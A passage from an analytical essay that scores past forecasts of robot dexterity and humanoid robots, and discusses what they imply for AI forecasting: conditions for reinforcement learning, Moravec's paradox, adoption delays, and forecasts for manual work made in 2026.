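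| MIT Technology Review, 2019 | Robot dexterity | 2022–2024 | Missed | Fairly clear |
| Musk, 2021 | A prototype humanoid | 2022 | Correct | Clear |
| Musk, 2024 | "genuinely useful humanoid robots" inside Tesla | 2025 | Missed | Fairly clear |
| Musk, 2025 | Several thousand robots built and doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed | Clear on useful work |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | Open, no early arrival | "Dexterous" is undefined |
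| Brooks, 2018 | Laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Apparently correct | Fairly clear |
| Holson, 2025 | Hardest household tasks, except the dress shirt | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Most done by December 2025 | Clear for the tasks done |

### Forecasts too vague to score

Some of the best-known claims can't go in the table. Frey and Osborne's 47% figure is about what machines could do, so testing it exactly would require judging whether hundreds of occupations could technically be automated.

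Andrychowicz expected OpenAI's method to lead to the widespread adoption of robots, but he gave no year. He could still claim to have been right if reinforcement learning in simulation trains most working robots in 2050. Abbeel promised that teaching a robot would take a day, but gave no success rate or deadline.

Osaro planned to launch with robot makers and their customers in 2017, but a launch could mean anything from a single trial with one customer to a thousand robots at work. Musk's promise in 2024 that Optimus robots would "walk among you" is also vague. The robots were already walking among his guests that evening, so it is unclear what more had to happen for the promise to be kept.

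Sceptics also made untestable claims. Irpan wrote in 2018 that the prospects for deep reinforcement learning were worth revisiting in a few years, and Brøndmo placed robot help for older people in "a more distant future". Both statements were sensible, but almost any outcome would have been consistent with them.

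## What the episode implies for forecasting AI

In 2016, machine learning researchers forecast too early a date for robots folding laundry and too late a date for robots running. Adding five years to every date would have made the laundry forecast more accurate but the running forecast less so. A useful lesson has to account for both errors and should also apply to other kinds of AI.

### Four conditions for learning by trial and error

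Success at one task is good evidence of likely success at another only if both offer similar conditions for learning. Deep reinforcement learning works best with a fast and accurate simulator, quick and easy restarts, a score that captures the goal, and failures that do little harm. Irpan named most of these conditions in 2018, so the lesson doesn't come only from hindsight.

| Task | Fast simulator | Cheap restarts | Score that captures the goal | Tolerable failure |
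|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, the rules are exact | Yes | Yes, a win or a loss | Yes |
| Walking | Good enough, once engineers had modelled the motors | Yes, in simulation | Mostly, through speed and direction | Falls cost nothing in simulation but can damage a robot |
| Folding cloth | Poor | No, the cloth needs crumpling again | Partly, since a person often judges the result | Yes, a bad fold harms nothing |
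| Mathematics and coding | Yes, a computer can check answers or run programs | Yes | Good for a numerical answer, weaker for a program | Yes in training, not always in use |

An expert can easily misjudge these conditions, as the example of walking shows. In the 2021 podcast interview in which he explained why OpenAI had left robotics, Zaremba also recalled why it had chosen a video game as an early project. He gave simulated humanoid walking as an example of a toy task, according to a transcript posted by the writer gwern. People had made simulated figures walk for years, he said, "but none of it works in reality". Two years before the interview came out, the Zurich team had made a four-legged robot run with a policy trained in simulation. The early simulators were inadequate, but engineers had improved them.

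Cloth clearly meets only the last condition, yet by early 2026 robots were folding some of it for paying customers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, describes a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA puts its speed at about 60% of a person's. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so either the folds were elaborate or the 60% figure overstates its speed. The company's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Towels vary much less than a family's clothes, but they are still soft and hard to simulate.

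Most of the recent results in handling objects that Rivière and Denain describe came from large pretrained models. The four conditions therefore help predict when a robot can learn a task from scratch by trial and error, but they are a poor guide to when robots will do the task by some other method.

Mathematics and programming meet the conditions better than any handling task. A language model writes an answer, and software compares it with the known solution or runs the program through a set of tests. The model receives a reward if the answer passes. A data centre can run thousands of attempts at once, with no physical objects to reset between them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training of this kind had raised a model's score on problems from an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

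Occasional success at the start of training is arguably a fifth condition. Robot arms seldom met it until researchers wrote a script or recorded human examples. Pretraining on text had taught DeepSeek's model enough mathematics to solve some of the problems, so training didn't depend on a lucky first success. The model began close to the 20% success rate that Ibarz and colleagues had recommended for robots.

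AI also improved quickly at software work in 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3 hours and 6 minutes after METR added a new model on 8 May. Better pretraining and other changes probably contributed, so these figures don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

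The score for programming is still imperfect. A program can pass every test and be nearly impossible to maintain, and an error that does no harm in training may be expensive in a bank's payment system. A forecaster should therefore expect faster progress on programming tasks with good tests than on a programmer's whole job.

The work of resetting robots makes them harder to forecast as well as harder to train. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testing a robot requires either large-scale simulation or physical hardware, and that someone has to reset the hardware between trials. Language tests require none of this, so it is much easier to draw a trend line for language models.

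### Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule

Another possible rule is that machines will take over the skills humans find effortless last. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, defends a version of this rule in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil starts from the size of the human genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes of information. Storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to encode our skills directly, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's general structure and the way it learns.

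Erdil then compares the brain with AI systems. A person's brain carries out between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30, while the leading AI systems use at least as much computation and far more data. He reasons that if people still do better at something, they must have a better way of learning it. Like Moravec, he expects this advantage to be greatest in skills that evolved long ago, such as seeing and moving, but he adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival.

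Erdil therefore argues that AI should master a task earlier if evolution has done little to refine the skill, and if the AI can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He suggests that large differences between people with the same amount of training are a rough sign that evolution has done little to refine a skill. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. He expected AI to automate much of mathematics, scientific reasoning, programming and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

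In 2016 the rule would have correctly predicted that fluent chatbots would arrive before robots that do housework. It would also have cast doubt on the forecast that robots would fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by 2022. But it would have done worse at comparing robot legs with robot hands. Animals were walking and running hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands like ours, so judged by age alone, legs should have been the harder problem. Two-legged running is much more recent, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because four-legged robots also got ahead of robot hands.

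The second part of Erdil's rule can explain this, because a simulator gives a walking robot almost unlimited practice. But a forecaster then has to know whether the simulator is good enough, which can't be inferred from evolution. The four conditions provide most of the explanation in this comparison.

Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox as a forecasting tool. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he explains why it seems more convincing than it should. Researchers give little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are hard for only one of the two, and any such set of tasks will appear to confirm the paradox.

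This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against Erdil's version, because someone forecasting jobs mainly wants to know the order in which AI will learn the tasks people are still paid to do. Employers have already automated most work that is easy for computers, and nobody is paid to do impossible tasks. The paradox could therefore be false for tasks in general and still give roughly the right order for the remaining jobs.

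Narayanan's example of computer vision fits Erdil's argument less well. Performance jumped around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began training deep networks on graphics processors, even though recognising objects is an evolutionarily ancient skill and the paradox would have been a reason to expect slow progress. Erdil could answer that the jump still came about sixty years after computers outdid people at arithmetic. Both points are fair, because the paradox is about the order in which machines acquire skills and can't be used to date a breakthrough. Narayanan concludes that relying on it gives false comfort about robots, since a breakthrough could come at any time.

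Narayanan finds it more useful to distinguish closed domains, which have fixed rules, from open ones such as law and scientific research. Chess programs can get accurate feedback on millions of moves, but nobody can provide the same for millions of legal arguments. In 2016 this distinction would have supported confidence about Go and doubt about robots in homes. A forecaster relying on it would probably also have doubted, wrongly, that one program could soon answer questions on almost any subject. Narayanan maintains that AI still cannot replace human expertise in open domains, which would take more than answering questions well.

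### The delay between ability and use

Narayanan would like people to spend less effort predicting breakthroughs, because a new ability usually takes years to change working life. He and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats inventing a method, developing it into useful products and adopting those products as separate processes, each with its own obstacles. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo had been testing self-driving cars on public roads for more than 15 years before many people began to consider how to respond to them.

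Humanoid robots partly fit this pattern. The market research firm Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 humanoids built in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before, but real-world use grew by only 10%. Robots also tend to become reliable long after they first succeed at a task. Rivière and Denain describe a Google DeepMind robot that learned to lace a shoe from 2,000 human examples but succeeded only 70% of the time. On a messier version of the task, with 3,000 examples, it succeeded 40% of the time. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but the robots needed teleoperation in many unusual situations.

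Most of the delay with robot hands, however, came before there was a working product to adopt. Factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors that already worked, but nobody in 2018 could have bought a robot that reliably tidied a house. Companies have been less hesitant to adopt robots that can do the job. Amazon's Robin was moving millions of parcels a day by 2023, and Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots. The history of robot labour therefore supports the claim that ability, reliability and adoption come at different times, but it is weak evidence that adoption must be slow once a machine works.

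The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI may spread much faster than electricity did because companies can copy software almost instantly. This objection is stronger for language models than for robots, but Epoch AI observes that even leading language models had limited economic impact after matching industry experts on an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. It suggests that benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. If so, the models still lacked some of the ability those jobs require, and slow adoption explains only part of the gap between benchmark results and economic impact.

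A forecast is easier to judge if it gives separate dates for the first success, a stated error rate and a stated number of machines at work. Otherwise, an optimist may count a single successful trial as the arrival of a technology, and a sceptic may treat the absence of sales as proof that nothing has improved.

### What caution alone would have missed

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that neither side can see in full. A match often lasts about 45 minutes, and a player makes thousands of decisions. Zaremba recalled that when OpenAI took up the game, people said existing reinforcement learning had no chance of mastering it. Some people at OpenAI had suggested that reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Zaremba said Elon Musk had proposed the game because success at something so complicated would be undeniable.

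OpenAI's researchers considered several other kinds of algorithm, but Zaremba said the surprise was that existing methods worked extremely well with enough computing power. In April 2019 the company's program beat the reigning Dota world champions 2–0, although the players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Zaremba also acknowledged that the team had done more Dota-specific work than he thought ideal. He recalled the doubters years later and didn't name them, so it is unclear how many experts shared their view.

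Dota meets the four conditions fairly well. It runs on a computer, a new match costs almost nothing, the winner is clear and losing does no harm. The length of a match was a reason for doubt. But general caution about bold claims would not have helped distinguish Dota from the robot hand, which OpenAI trained with much of the same code. A forecaster who had learned only caution from robots would have been wrong about Dota, about running robots and about most of Holson's first list of household tasks.

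Cautious forecasts can also assume that future AI will resemble present AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Erdil also criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that language models could affect (20%) by the share of that work he assumed would be worth automating (23%) and by the cost savings (about 15%). Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for better versions of existing language models but leaves out everything AI might learn to do over the decade.

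Erdil recommends extrapolating trends for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and reasoning from basic requirements for tasks it can't do at all. His own attempt at the second kind of forecast shows how uncertain it is. He supposed that finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each power of ten equally likely. Researchers had already used up to 10³⁰, and he expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he thought other considerations should raise it.

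The answer depends heavily on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for this. Erdil also assumed that AI could have as much training data as a person on most tasks, but touch may be an exception, as Brooks has argued. People reasoned in a similar way when they expected capable robot hands to follow from success at Atari and Go, because both games and robots involve turning pixels into actions. Reasoning from basic requirements can identify a possibility that a trend line misses, but it can also leave out a requirement that nobody has noticed.

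### How much one episode can show

Robot labour is a single case, so it should change a forecaster's mind only moderately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks two views equally likely. If experts are generally too optimistic about AI, a bold forecast has an 80% chance of coming true late. If they are too cautious as often as they are too optimistic, the chance is 50%. The late arrival of robot hands then raises the probability of general over-optimism from 50% to 62%, and the early arrival of running robots lowers it to 39%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which cases the forecaster includes.

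People remember bold claims better than cautious ones. The promise of factories full of learning machines is more memorable than Hassabis's remark in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's method could make progress on some real problems, such as protein folding. By 2020 DeepMind had made a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins, though mainly with supervised learning. Expectations after Go therefore look wildly inflated if one collects only the claims about robots, but sound if one collects only those about proteins. A fair test needs a list of forecasts written down in advance, such as the 2016 survey, though even that covered only a few manual tasks.

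The change of method makes the episode harder to interpret. The 2016 forecast that deep reinforcement learning would soon let robots do useful manual work was wrong, but the broader forecast that some form of machine learning would eventually do so may turn out to be right. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks now starts from a large pretrained model. They cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, based on 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a pretrained model did as well as or better than specialist models on nearly all tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from QT-Opt in 2018 would have been relying on a method that was about to take a smaller role in the field.

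Forecasts about a method and forecasts about a task therefore need separate scores, because a forecaster can be wrong about the method and right about the task, as happened with proteins. The verdict on reinforcement learning has also changed once already, since it has come back as the final stage of training robots.

### Forecasts for manual work in 2026

Many prominent forecasts of general AI exclude physical work, so they could prove correct even if people, not robots, still did all plumbing repairs. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considers an AI system general if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.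 Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

FutureSearch, which compares the forecasts of individual AI researchers, also limits its definition to "purely cognitive labor". These definitions make sense for tracking software, but a headline about "general" AI can easily mislead readers who assume the term covers physical work such as plumbing.

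The forecasting site Metaculus has a question that includes physical tasks. According to *ETAI White Paper* (2024), the median forecast was 2062 in 2020, 2042 in 2022 and 2032 by November 2024. It was still 2032 in July 2026. The white paper predicts that robotics will lag behind cognitive work. It is hard to tell how much weight the forecasters gave to the physical tasks, because most of the news that moved their estimates was about language models.

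In July 2026, Metaculus showed a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be available for under $20,000 by 2030. The site's reasons for the high figure include uncertainty about the criteria for resolving the question and the many robots that already cost less than that. A cheap robot that learns a few tasks could meet the criteria even if it couldn't do a manual worker's job.

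Economists also take household robots seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that 69 leading economists gave a 47% chance to a scenario for 2030 that includes robots doing basic tasks in homes. The scenario also includes other advances, so the figure isn't a forecast for robots alone. The underlying working paper, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), also includes a scenario with faster progress, in which AI can do many physical as well as cognitive tasks.

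Other economic models leave manual work to people. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, model an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15% a year, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. If robots improved at the same time, some of those jobs might disappear too.

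People closer to robotics tend to be more cautious. At an industry summit in December 2025, Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on touch, told Fortune (2025) that humanoids had "a very, very big hill to climb". After interviewing many roboticists, Understanding AI concluded in September 2026 that the remaining problems would take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) is more agnostic, calling it unclear whether robotics is improving along the same kind of exponential curve as METR has measured for software.

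The most important argument for much earlier dates is that AI could speed up robotics research. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do human work at a competitive cost would also lead to capable robots. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many people in San Francisco expect a superintelligent system to work out how to build robots as capable as humans.

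This could happen partly through programming, at which AI has recently improved so much. AI systems might cheaply build the simulated objects and write the rewards that each new handling task requires. They would still need measurements of how real objects slip, squash and tear. Collecting these takes physical experiments, which would not run any faster with an AI analysing the results.

Early evidence on how general AI models can help robots is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested models that supervised a vision-language-action model as it controlled a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, and the strongest ones helped on tasks the robot couldn't do alone. On other tasks, supervision still made the robot perform slightly worse than it did alone. The experiment tested only supervision during a task, so it doesn't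 show how much AI could contribute to designing better robots.

Companies would also have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine a scenario in which robots can do most manual tasks within a few years. Demand would be almost unlimited, since billions of people do physical work, but robots can't be copied like software. The AI Frontiers article estimates that physical output would double about once a year in a fully automated economy. If humanoid production doubled every year from the 20,000 built in 2025, the total ever built would pass one billion in 2040.
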